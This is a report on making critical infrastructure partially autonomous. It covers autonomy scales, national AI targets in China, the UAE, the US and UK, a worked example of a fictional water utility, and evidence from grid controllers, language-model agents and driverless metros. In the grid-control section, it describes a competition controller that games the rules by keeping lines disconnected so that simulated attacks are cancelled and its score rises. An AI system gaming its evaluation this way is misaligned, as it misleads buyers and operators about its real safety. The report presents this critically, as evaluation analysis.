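# Partially Autonomous Critical Infrastructure as a National Goal, and the Risks of Automating Essential Services

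## What it means for infrastructure to be partially autonomous

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems and services whose loss would seriously harm public health, safety, security or the economy. Power, water, transport and communications are the usual examples, but governments include more. A 2022 European Union directive covers eleven sectors. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists them as energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

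Critical infrastructure is partially autonomous when software may make some defined decisions, within set limits, without a person approving each one, and people make the rest. The definition depends on what the software is permitted to do, regardless of how capable it is. A float switch that starts a pump when a tank runs low acts without anyone's approval, while a very capable model that only drafts advice for an operator has no autonomy in this sense. Most services already contain some of each, so the useful question is who or what has authority over each decision.

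### From the sensor to the business network

The riskiest of these decisions move physical things. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and railway signals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of running such a system. In an open loop, the output follows established settings, as when a dosing pump injects the same amount of chlorine every hour. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the control, as when a probe downstream measures the chlorine and the pump corrects its dose. In manual mode, people do everything. A closed loop already makes thousands of decisions a day without approval. Few people find this alarming, because each decision is small and engineers can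 predict nearly everything the loop might do.

Engineers usually draw operational technology (OT) as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each layer.

Level 0 consists of field devices, the sensors and actuators, such as a chlorine probe or the motor on a valve. They mostly supply AI with data. Level 1 holds the local controllers, small rugged computers that each keep one process steady by repeating a simple rule. Some newer controllers also run a lightweight, pre-trained model that spots anomalies, balances loads or keeps equipment in a known safe state. Level 2 contains the supervisory systems for a single process or line, including the screens that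 operators watch. Models at this level are used to find early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Level 3 covers a whole site and includes the historian, the database of past readings. Models use those readings to predict which machines will need maintenance, and may also recommend actions to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies use large language models and AI agents to improve business processes, and analyse plant and office data together to detect threats.

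In most of CISA's examples below the business network, the model produces an alert or a recommendation, and a person then acts. A supervisory controller is software that chooses targets (setpoints), which simpler local controllers then carry out. It belongs at level 2 or 3, where models are already used, but its output reaches the pumps without a person acting on it first.

Where the software runs also matters. Companies commonly put a buffer zone between levels 3 and 4 of the Purdue model. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives sample rules that let copies of the historian's data pass through the buffer but block connections from the business network to the plant. Software that only gives advice can work within these rules, because the data flow out and a person carries the advice back. A controller that runs in a supplier's cloud and sends setpoints to the pumps needs a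 connection into the plant, which the buffer is meant to block. SANS, a security training organisation, acknowledges that the Purdue model has limitations given how technology has changed since the 1990s, and remote control of this kind is a fair example.

### Rules, models and agents

Fixed automation follows rules that engineers wrote. The standard example is ladder logic, a way of programming local controllers that looks like a relay diagram. An engineer can read the program and tell what the controller will do. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so nobody can read its behaviour off in the same way. If the model only makes recommendations, an operator sees its output and may ignore it, but if the model acts, its output goes straight to the equipment. The model file may be the same in both cases, and a company can switch from recommending to acting by changing one connection.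 An auditor who inspects only the model will miss that change.

An AI agent is an AI system, often built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through software tools. A supervisory controller produces a few numbers, and engineers can clip each one to a safe interval. An agent is much harder to constrain because it can take any action its tools permit, in any order. CISA also points out that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs.

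Standards bodies and governments define "autonomous" differently. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026), a report from the European telecom standards body, reserves the word for systems that adapt. It describes automation as working predictably in circumstances that designers foresaw, and autonomy as coping with change but being less predictable. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board used the word for automating a particular function within programmed limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. The Board's definition covers even a float switch, which is only automatic under ETSI's.

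The Board's sense of the term is more useful for infrastructure because a regulator can check what a system is permitted to do and within what limits, whereas adaptation comes in degrees. ETSI's distinction still matters when judging test results, because last year's results are weaker evidence about a system that has since changed its own behaviour.

### Degrees of autonomy

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work of a partially automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. A waterworks may therefore largely automate the first two functions and leave the other two to people. Probes report every few seconds and a model forecasts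 tomorrow's demand, but a person chooses the pumping plan and starts the pumps.

The ten-point scale for the decision function goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At point 1 the computer offers no help. At 4 it suggests a single option, at 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead. At 7 it acts and then reports, and at 10 it acts and ignores the person altogether. Partial autonomy begins at 6, the first point at which the computer can act without the person's approval.

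Sharma and Pursiainen describe much the same boundary in more common industry terms. A human *in* the loop approves each action, while a human *on* the loop watches and can intervene. They add two more modes. People are *out of* the loop where they are physically too slow to help, as when software balances a power grid within milliseconds, and they are *in command* where they set the goals and limits and handle crises. One service may use several modes at once because the right mode depends on the function.

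Parasuraman and colleagues offered their scheme as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. But Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes, report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance. The four functions are therefore useful for describing what software does at a plant, but they are a poor substitute for testing the arrangement with real operators.

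### Railway grades and telecom levels

Industries tend to prefer a single number for the level of automation. Urban railways use grades of automation, which run from grade 1 (non-automated) to grade 4 (unattended) in the international standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025). *Automated metros*, a page from the international public transport association UITP, includes a grade 0 for driving on sight, like a tram in street traffic. The grade depends on which basic functions of running a train staff perform and which the system performs. At grade 2, according to Siemens, the driver starts the train, and the system drives it to the next station, stops it precisely at the platform and opens the doors. At grade 3 there is no driver, but an attendant can step in during an emergency. At grade 4 the train needs no staff on board.

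Telecom companies rate the autonomy of their networks on a scale from 0 to 5. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, assigns five kinds of task to people, the system or both. In this framework, "intent" is the goal that the network has to meet.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
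| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 | System | System | System | System | System |

Apart from intent, these are the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues in a different order. The *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) from TM Forum, the telecom industry's association, divides the tasks in the same way but names the levels differently. Its level 2 is called the "partial autonomous network", but people still make every decision at that level, so it is not the goal despite the shared word "partial".

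### Why one number for a whole service is misleading

In the telecom table, software takes over execution first and decisions late, which suits a network where the system can apply settings that people have chosen. The waterworks with automatic sensing and forecasting but hand-operated pumps doesn't fit any row. Its awareness matches level 3 or above, its analysis level 4 or above, its decisions level 2 at most, and its execution only level 0. Any single level would be wrong about something an inspector needs to know.

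An autonomy level may also cover only part of an operator's work. In the "applicability" row of TM Forum's table, levels 1 to 4 apply to select scenarios, and only level 5 applies to all of them. A scenario is a job combined with a part of the network, such as fault management on the radio side. The level 4 validation that Australia's NBN Co earned in June 2026 covers one job, handling a weather condition that bends radio signals, in one part of the network. The claim to work without human intervention applies only to the "standard operational flow" (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). An operator with two validated scenarios may still be at level 2 or 3 overall. Similarly, a railway line may have the control equipment on only part of its length.

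A grade can also misdescribe a line's service even when it describes the equipment correctly. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* found that some metros with grade 4 lines put attendants on every train, for instance to help passengers. The formal definition assumes that any staff on board are needed to run the train, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, where attendants close the doors. The report therefore had to coin a new label, "attended GoA4".

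Averaging autonomy scores across functions can hide where the risk lies. EANTC's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* gives the test laboratory's scores for one Huawei network system: 4.0 for setting up services, 3.6 for fault management and 3.8 for optimisation. The mean of 3.8 hides the system's lower score for fault management, the function needed when something breaks. The distortion could be far larger in a water company. If people run nine functions by hand and software doses the chlorine without human involvement, the average level is low, even though most of the new danger comes from the chlorine dosing.

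### A working definition in five parts

A usable description of partial autonomy covers one function at a time. It names the function and specifies what the system is authorized to do, within what limits, how long it may operate without review, and who can take over.

The automated function should be narrow enough for an engineer to test, such as "set the chlorine dose at the north works" rather than "manage water quality." The lowest level of authority is shadow mode, in which the system makes decisions on live data and the company records them without carrying them out. The next levels, in order, are recommending actions, acting unless someone objects, and acting and reporting afterwards.

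A partially autonomous system may act only within its operating envelope, a stated set of conditions and limits. Because the controller itself may be faulty, a separate, simpler mechanism called a protection layer must stop or override it when it crosses a limit. Protection layers can fail too, and engineers express this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when needed. A single fault can also disable several supposedly separate systems at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the controller and its protection layer both rely on one chlorine probe, a bad probe makes both fail.

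The railway grades and telecom levels should specify how long a system may run before someone reviews what it has been doing, but neither does. Checking a controller every morning is quite different from checking it once a year, even if its authority is the same. CISA warns that models may become less accurate as they process data unlike their training data, so a permission may no longer be sound six months after it was granted.

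Takeover requires a named person and a fallback, which is the conventional automation or manual operation that the service returns to when operators remove the AI. Stouffer and colleagues recommend that OT degrade gracefully, from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. 3GPP gives human-reviewed decisions the highest authority at every level of autonomy, including level 5, but this rule is of little use unless someone on shift knows how to run the plant.

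### The example utility

One example is a fictional water company with 200,000 customers, two treatment works and one operator on duty at night. Customers use 40 million litres a day, or 200 litres each, and the tanks hold 20 million litres, enough for 12 hours at average demand. An AI supervisory controller sets pump schedules and chlorine doses every five minutes, and local controllers at the works carry them out.

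| Part | The example controller |
|---|---|
| Function | Pump schedules and chlorine doses at both treatment works |
| Authority | Sends new setpoints every five minutes without approval; the operator is on the loop |
| Limits | Tank levels and chlorine doses must stay between floors and ceilings that engineers set; beyond these, protection layers override the controller |
| Time without review | One night; day staff go through the log each morning |
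| Takeover | The night operator, who can return either works to conventional automation or run it by hand |

Everything else stays with people, including repairs and any warning to the public not to drink the water.

The company's safety target is at most one hazardous event caused by the controller in 100 years. The controller makes 288 rounds of decisions a day, or about 105,000 a year, so the target allows roughly one hazardous event in 10.5 million rounds. To show that it meets the target, the company will need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The table begins to specify that use.

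The table also exposes some weak points. Putting the operator in the loop would mean 96 approvals in an eight-hour night, on top of other work, and few people would consider the later ones carefully. The two functions share every row, although a bad pump schedule empties a tank over hours while a bad chlorine dose leaves the works with the water. The company still has to decide whether to give both the same authority. The last row depends on one person, who would have to run two plants if both needed hand control on the same night, with at most 12 hours of water in the tanks.

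## Setting the national goal

National plans are much vaguer than the example utility's table. A government may call for AI in the power grid without deciding whether the software will advise human operators or replace them. The plans below differ widely in how much authority they imply for the software, and in whether anyone could later check that the country had met them.

### China's energy plans

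China's main text is *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), in which the country's planning commission (the NDRC) and the National Energy Administration instruct provinces and state-owned companies. The two agencies want at least five specialised large models in deep use in industries such as power grids, coal, and oil and gas by 2027, along with at least ten demonstration projects that others can copy. They also want companies to explore using AI in 100 typical scenarios. Their goal for 2030 is for China's energy AI to have generally reached a world-leading level.

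An inspector could count the models and projects, but exploring a scenario requires little, and the agencies do not name a ranking for judging the 2030 aim. None of the headline numbers measures how well the energy supply works.

The authority that the agencies have in mind varies with the function:

| Function | What the agencies describe | Authority implied |
|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch (deciding which power stations run) | "Auxiliary decision-making and dispatch control" | Recommending, possibly acting |
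| Emergency power repairs | Early warning, damage analysis, help with response plans | Recommending |
| Maintenance of power equipment | Agents that sense, decide and execute | Acting, but on what is unclear |
| Virtual power plants (batteries, chargers and flexible loads run as one station) | Software that turns the grid's orders into control instructions | Acting within those orders |
| Oil and gas pipelines | "Black screen" regulation | Acting, with people mostly absent |
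| Coal faces | Routine unmanned operation | Acting |

"Auxiliary" decision-making in grid dispatch means advising a human dispatcher. "Dispatch control" could mean more, but the agencies only want companies to explore it. The wording on maintenance is more ambitious, but its list of applications includes writing work orders. An agent that "executes" by sending a crew to inspect a transformer has far less power over the public than one that disconnects the transformer. Both fit the text, so each company has to decide which one it is building.

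Software gets the most authority in places where people would otherwise be in danger, such as coal faces. Pipelines are an exception, because "black screen" regulation replaces people who work in a control room. A translator's note defines the term as automation that needs little or no human input under normal circumstances, but the agencies do not specify who takes over when circumstances are abnormal.

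On 8 April 2026, the National Energy Administration and three other agencies released a second text, the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). "Two-way" means energy companies supply clean power for computing while AI improves the energy system. Wang (2026), in *四部门发文促进人工智能与能源双向赋能*, counts 29 tasks in the plan. The plan's aims for 2030 are harder to judge than the 2027 targets. According to Xinhua's *China to boost mutual empowerment of AI, energy* (2026), the use of AI in the energy sector should be "considerably improved" by then.

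The work has become more concrete. The National Energy Administration's notice of 14 May, *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026), names a first batch of 51 high-value scenarios for AI in energy, including drafting and evaluating grid plans. Energy companies with such a scenario can team up with an AI supplier and apply to run a pilot. If the agency counts these scenarios towards the 100, it is about halfway there, but the listed scenarios are still far from being working systems.

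### The Emirates' 50 per cent

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set a target of having 50% of government sectors, services and operations use AI agents within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The prime minister spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and of models that carry out a series of actions without human intervention. This would give AI more authority than China's agencies propose for grid dispatch.

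Its reach into infrastructure is much smaller than the figure suggests. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* describes a first phase that covers federal services to citizens, residents and businesses, plus "general public services". That last category could include a water or power utility, but the Cabinet named none. The framework assigns roles to ministries and federal bodies, and the programme looks mainly administrative so far. The Cabinet dealt separately with health, which the EU counts as critical infrastructure. It adopted a policy on AI in healthcare and ordered a draft law covering safety standards and liability.

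Copying the target would be risky for a utility. A percentage of "sectors, services and operations" has no obvious denominator, so a ministry could count renewing a permit and running a hospital as one service each. The government will also assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt agentic AI and on their speed. This gives managers good reason to automate whatever is easiest to convert, and to widen the software's authority before testing is finished. The programme includes phases and continuous performance assessment, and each ministry's team must set its own indicators, which may correct the incentive if they measure results.

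### The United States and Britain

The American documents are mostly about protection. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), released on 26 November, announces a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Energy Department officials use AI to find weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). S&P Global (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse launched in July that uses frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos to tell defenders which flaws to fix first. People still make the repairs, but these uses automate the gathering and analysis of information, in the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues.

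Washington also has less power to order anything bolder. About 80% of the owners and operators of American critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, so a national target would have to work through regulators, subsidies or persuasion. The same companies already use AI to manage load in real time and, more recently, use several agents at once to support decisions. Autonomy in American utilities could therefore increase considerably without the government adopting it as a goal.

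Britain is still collecting views through *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), a call for evidence that the UK government published in September. Its ministerial foreword presents AI as a way to help provide affordable, home-grown power. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement that the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

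A water company could not tell from that principle alone whether its controller is acceptable. If control requires a person in the loop, the example utility's controller violates the principle 288 times a day. If a person on the loop is enough, the night operator satisfies it. If people need only be in command, setting the goals and limits, then even a plant that nobody watches at night might comply. To be a usable goal, the principle would have to specify which kind of control each function requires.

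### Four reasons for wanting autonomy

Renewable power makes grids harder to run because wind and solar output varies with the weather. Zhu (2026), in *人工智能与能源双向赋能 全链条重塑能源发展格局*, reports this argument from Wang Hongzhi, the head of China's energy agency, who thinks AI can solve many problems that traditional methods cannot. His example is an advisory model that tracks changes in wind and solar output and helps draft dispatch plans. Zhu's own example from Suzhou is better evidence for autonomy. A virtual power plant there, which directly controls air conditioning, batteries and charging stations, cut demand by 30 megawatts within five minutes. Dispatchers could not have phoned that many businesses in that time, but the software needed authority over only a narrow function.

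Software also can't release energy that hasn't been stored. According to Asia Society's *China Energy Brief*, China's plans for 2030 include 300 gigawatts of batteries and other new storage, 160 gigawatts of pumped hydropower, and an increase of over 40% in the grid's capacity to adjust. Most of the flexibility would come from this equipment. AI may help to use it well on ordinary days, but a more complex grid can also fail in more complex ways. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems handle cascading failures poorly when those failures go beyond the assumptions of their training.

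Another reason is the speed of attacks. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, warns that attackers now use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. If an attack can spread in minutes, it makes sense to let software cut a suspicious connection without waiting for a person to approve it. That doesn't mean software should also set the chlorine dose at a water plant. An AI controller gives attackers one more target, and cutting its connection is harmless only if the plant can run without it.

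Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, adds that companies are adopting AI in industrial systems faster than they are learning to monitor those systems. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, so he stands to benefit from this claim. Still, the coalition has similar priorities. It wants American policy to centre on operational resilience, which a company can improve with or without autonomy.

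Staff shortages are a weaker reason for autonomy than they seem. China's agencies give no figure for unfilled jobs. They want fewer people in coal mines, partly for safety, and robots in remote power plants, both of which are good uses of automation. The staff savings in a control room are doubtful. If the example utility dismissed its night operator because the controller rarely needed help, it would lose the only person who can take over. Autonomy also creates new shortages of skilled staff. China's agencies want to train people who understand both energy systems and AI, and the Emirates plan to train 80,000 federal employees.

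Balancing supply and demand is also costly. The Asia Society notes that grid operators in China turn away a lot of clean power, so power stations burn more coal. Better scheduling would help, and software is good at it. CCPIT's *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026) describes a plant manager who asked an energy system, in ordinary language, to put urgent orders first and charge the batteries while power was cheap. The system produced a full schedule within seconds. A manager can read such a schedule before it runs, so much of the saving may not depend on autonomy.

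The example utility's tanks let it pump at night, when electricity is cheaper, and the operator could approve one pumping plan each evening. By running the controller in shadow mode, the utility could work out how much more it would save by changing the plan every five minutes. If the difference were small, it would have little reason to accept the added risk.

### The Carnegie objection

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They expect real benefits from AI but worry that dependence on it will grow until it is too expensive to undo.

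AI is becoming essential to managing power grids and communications, but it also depends on infrastructure, because data centres need power, water and telecom links. If the example utility ran its controller in a distant data centre, a storm that took down the region's telecom network could cut the utility off from its controller in the same hour that the pumps lost power and somebody had to restart them.

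They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. As a precedent, they point to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They think the stakes are higher this time. A control system failure at a water utility may cut off the water, whereas a model failure at a bank may mean a needless fraud alert for a customer.

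The internet comparison is a good argument for putting safeguards in place before a service comes to depend on the software, but a weak argument against using AI, since few utilities would want to go back to the 1980s. Supporters of a national goal can also reply that delay does harm, for example when miners die in accidents that unmanned equipment might have prevented. They are right, but this reply works best for services that can safely shut down. A mine can stop work when its software fails, while a water supply cannot stop for long.

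The argument about money is more doubtful. Pendleton and colleagues believe the momentum behind AI is strong enough to absorb the burden of resilience measures, but they also say the investment is concentrated in a handful of private companies. A water company would have to pay for spare controllers, drills and night staff out of its customers' bills. Unless a government shifts some of that cost elsewhere, the organisations with the most to protect will often be the least able to pay for these measures.

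No utility can solve the whole problem alone. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on, so that one failed component does not bring down the rest. A water company can ask its supplier which data centre runs the controller, but it cannot find out how many other utilities rely on the same one.

### Adoption targets and service targets

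The Emirates' 50% and China's 100 scenarios are adoption targets, which measure how much technology a country has installed, whereas a service target measures what customers receive. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai streamlines power connections for businesses* (2026) gives a good example of a service target. A business that needs no more than 200 kilowatts must get its low-voltage connection within 5 working days, or within 15 if the supplier has to work on external lines. Because the rule specifies who qualifies, the deadline and what changes it, a business owner can tell whether the city has met the target.

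Reliability is usually measured by the time an average customer spends without supply and the number of interruptions. Shantou Power Supply Bureau's *南方电网广东汕头供电局2025年第4季度供电质量情况* gives 1.94 hours and 0.60 interruptions per household for a city in southern China. The title refers to the fourth quarter of 2025, but the hours fit the bureau's reliability percentages only if they cover the whole year. The average also combines urban areas, where 99.9932% reliability means about 36 minutes without power over a year, with rural areas, where 99.9744% means about 2 hours and 15 minutes. A target should therefore state its period and set a limit for the worst-served group as well as for the average.

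Adoption targets are useful because suppliers and training colleges need to know what to prepare for, and a country can't learn how a controller behaves in service until a company runs one. China's ten demonstration projects are easy to defend on those grounds. But the number of projects is a poor measure of success, because a country can reach its target while the service gets worse.

### Two draft goals for water supply

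An adoption goal for water might read:

> By the end of 2030, companies that supply at least half of the country's water customers will each let an AI supervisory controller set pump schedules without human approval at one or more treatment works.

This target is clearer than most of the national texts because it names the function, the authority and the date. But a company could meet it with a controller at only its smallest works, even if the company could no longer run that works by hand.

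A service goal might read:

> From 2030, every water company with more than 100,000 customers will keep unplanned interruptions below five minutes per customer per year and keep chlorine at the tap within legal limits. If a treatment plant stops, the company will restart it within four hours. Twice a year, at night and without notice, an inspector will have the AI switched off, and the staff on shift will run every plant without it for 12 hours, with at least two of those hours by hand. Any company that fails the test will restrict its AI to recommending actions until the company passes.

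The numbers are illustrative, but a company should be able to derive its own. At the example utility, a failure may come when the tanks are half full, with 10 million litres left, and customers are using 2.5 million litres an hour, one and a half times the average rate. If both works stopped then, the tanks would be empty in four hours.

The night test is the part most relevant to autonomy. The example utility would probably fail it at first, because its single operator cannot run two works by hand. The adoption goal does not require this test, so the utility could meet that goal without discovering the problem. The utility could fix the problem by keeping a second person on call, and any estimate of what the controller saves should include the cost of that person.

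A company could also meet the service goal without AI. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake, or wants to build up a national AI industry, will see that as a defect. This hardly matters to water customers, because the usual reasons for autonomy are reliability, safety and cost, and a company that can improve those with an AI controller still has good reason to buy one.

Service figures can miss rare disasters. A target of five minutes per customer allows the example utility a million customer-minutes of interruption a year. Cutting off 10,000 people for 100 minutes would use all of that, but a chlorine overdose that reached every home would not count, because the water would still be flowing. The draft therefore includes a limit on chlorine, but even a good record proves little about rare events. A controller that caused a hazardous event once every ten years on average, ten times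 the company's limit, would still have about a 37% chance of going a decade without one, so the company needs the safety case as well as the record.

If 100 companies of this size each just met the target of one hazardous event in 100 years, the country should expect about one event a year. If they all bought the same controller, one bad update could cause many of those events on the same day, when emergency crews and tankers of clean water would be scarcest. A national goal therefore needs a limit on how many customers may depend on the same model or data centre, which no single utility can set for itself.

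## What existing automated services show

Power grids, metros, telecom networks and cooling plants already use software that acts without human approval. The evidence about this software comes from trials on working equipment, simulations, and companies' descriptions of their own products.

### Relays and generation control

The oldest example is the protection relay, a device that monitors the current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. It usually acts within about a tenth of a second, before a person could read the alarm. It may only disconnect one piece of equipment and, in some cases, reconnect it a fixed number of times in case the fault has cleared. It cannot start a generator or plan a new route for the power. If the relay or its breaker fails, a backup relay that waits slightly longer disconnects a larger part of the network.

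Automatic generation control has a wider task. Every few seconds, a computer in the control centre calculates how far a region is from balance and adjusts the output of selected power stations. Engineers call the imbalance the area control error:

Area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − target frequency)

The frequency bias, B, converts a frequency error into megawatts. Suppose a region exports 50 megawatts less than it promised, the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low, and B is 1,000 megawatts per hertz. The frequency error is equivalent to −20 megawatts, which brings the total error to −70 megawatts, so the computer signals the region's power stations to generate 70 megawatts more. People decide which stations take part and how much each may change its output. If the computer fails, the governors on the generators still react to changes in frequency,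 and dispatchers can phone the stations.

Relays and generation control are good evidence that a service can act safely without human approval. They are weaker evidence that learned controllers can do the same, because both traditionally follow fixed rules that engineers can check in advance.

### Learned control of the grid

Overloaded lines are a harder problem. Operators can relieve them by switching lines, rearranging connections inside substations, changing generator output, holding back wind and solar power, or using batteries. Each move shifts power onto other lines, and nobody could check all the combinations by hand.

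Since 2019, researchers have tested software on this problem in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, where each controller has to keep a simulated grid running. An early winner used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. Other researchers borrowed from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) continues that work. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller derived from the 2023 winner that combines switching with conventional optimisation and rules of thumb.

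Krame Kadurha's team entered the 2026 competition. It belongs to AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union, as *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) acknowledges. The simulated grid has 186 lines and 62 generators, and each test lasts one week in five-minute steps. Attacks cut lines without warning. At each step, the team's controller lists promising actions, simulates each ten minutes ahead, and chooses the one that best avoids overloads, wasted renewable power and costly changes to generators.

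The controller finished 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, failing in about one week out of 11. That rate would be intolerable on a real grid, but the competition is much harsher than ordinary operation, with an attack roughly every 32 hours in each of three regions. The controller was also fast enough, making 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds.

Machine learning contributed very little to this result. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried using it to propose actions, to rank them and to choose them directly. It brought no detectable benefit in proposing or ranking actions, and the model that chose them directly performed worse after training than before. The team limits this finding to the models they tested, but *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark developed with grid operators, also points to a need for new algorithms that can handle real physical systems.

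Part of the score also came from a loophole. The competition's rules cancel an attack in a region if one of the lines it could target is already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever it could. Over 764 practice weeks, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. On a real grid, an attacker could pick another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity. A buyer who sees only a supplier's simulation score cannot tell how much of it depends on such loopholes.

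Control rooms have been much more cautious. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to help operators relieve congestion in a working control room. It offers suggestions and leaves people in full control. At the edge of the grid, software might coordinate millions of car chargers and heat pumps, but according to the project page for PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a lack of safety guarantees has kept multi-agent reinforcement learning out of industrial use. The virtual power plant in Suzhou shows that software can already control such devices directly, though direct control doesn't necessarily require software that learns.

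### Language-model agents on grid tasks

Researchers have also given grid work to AI agents built on language models, so far mostly in experiments. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tackled voltage problems and overloads on standard test networks with at most 69 connection points. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which assesses how a new connection would affect the grid, picked the right software tool in 84% of 50 scenarios. An engineer has time to catch a wrong choice in a planning study, but might not during an overload.

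In a more demanding test, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 80 detailed checks to find the 20 most dangerous pairs of line outages among 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, found 30% of them on average, and its results varied widely between cases. A simple rule that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. GPT-5.5 could have matched the rule, because it had access to a tool that produced the same ranking. The agents could also adjust the generators to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried to.

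The results are much better in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which covers 41 kinds of task, such as calculating fault currents and choosing relay settings. A program scores each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the agent's explanation. An agent running GPT-5.5 produced workable answers to all 41 newly generated problems, and 40 of them earned full marks. In one case, all three agents in the main trial correctly disagreed with the scoring program about where a fault was.

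The results of the two tests may differ so much because Trashchenkov's problems are small and come with all the data needed to solve them, whereas Mylonas and colleagues made the agents decide where to look. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Another model, GLM-4.6, averaged 0.78 out of 1 on Trashchenkov's problems with one agent program and 0.44 with another, so a utility should test the complete agent. It should also treat these scores as a record of performance in mid-2026, since newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5.

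### Driverless metros

Driverless metros have a much longer record in public service. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) lists 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with 1,026 km of track. The total reached 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. The longest network on Hilotin's *List*, in Riyadh, is 176 km long.

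UITP expected the total length of automated metro lines to triple between 2018 and 2023 if projects went to plan, but it grew by only 64%. The newer forecast of more than 3,400 km by 2030 adds all 1,751 km of current projects to the existing network, so it also assumes that every project will finish on time.

RailwayNews' *The Ghost in the Machine* lists six functions that a person or machine must perform: starting the train, stopping it, operating the doors, watching the track, and responding to irregularities and to emergencies. On a driverless line, the train handles the routine functions itself. Staff in a control centre still change the timetable when something goes wrong, talk to passengers and organise evacuations. A separate system, automatic train protection, applies the brakes if the train goes too fast or is about to leave the section of track reserved for it. The driving software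 can therefore misjudge speed without causing a collision, as long as the protection works.

A metro's closed track removes most of the hard decisions. An automated tram has to predict whether a cyclist will turn in front of it, but fences, tunnels and platform doors keep almost everyone out of a metro train's way. To convert an existing line, a city has to pay for new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and barriers between platform and track, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. The city can recover the cost within a decade if the old equipment was due for replacement anyway.

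Track length shows that cities keep buying driverless metros, but it doesn't measure safety or punctuality. To judge those, a regulator would need to compare injuries and delays per train-kilometre on driverless lines with those on staffed lines of similar age. Otherwise, the regulator might credit the software with benefits that come from new trains and platform doors.

### Telecom networks

Telecom operators make bolder claims about autonomy, usually for narrower jobs. TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs' progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that they increasingly declare level 4 autonomy "in specific network domains". At Australia's NBN Co, an AI agent handling weather-related problems predicts when radio signals will degrade, finds the cause, then writes and carries out a fix, which the system can automatically undo.

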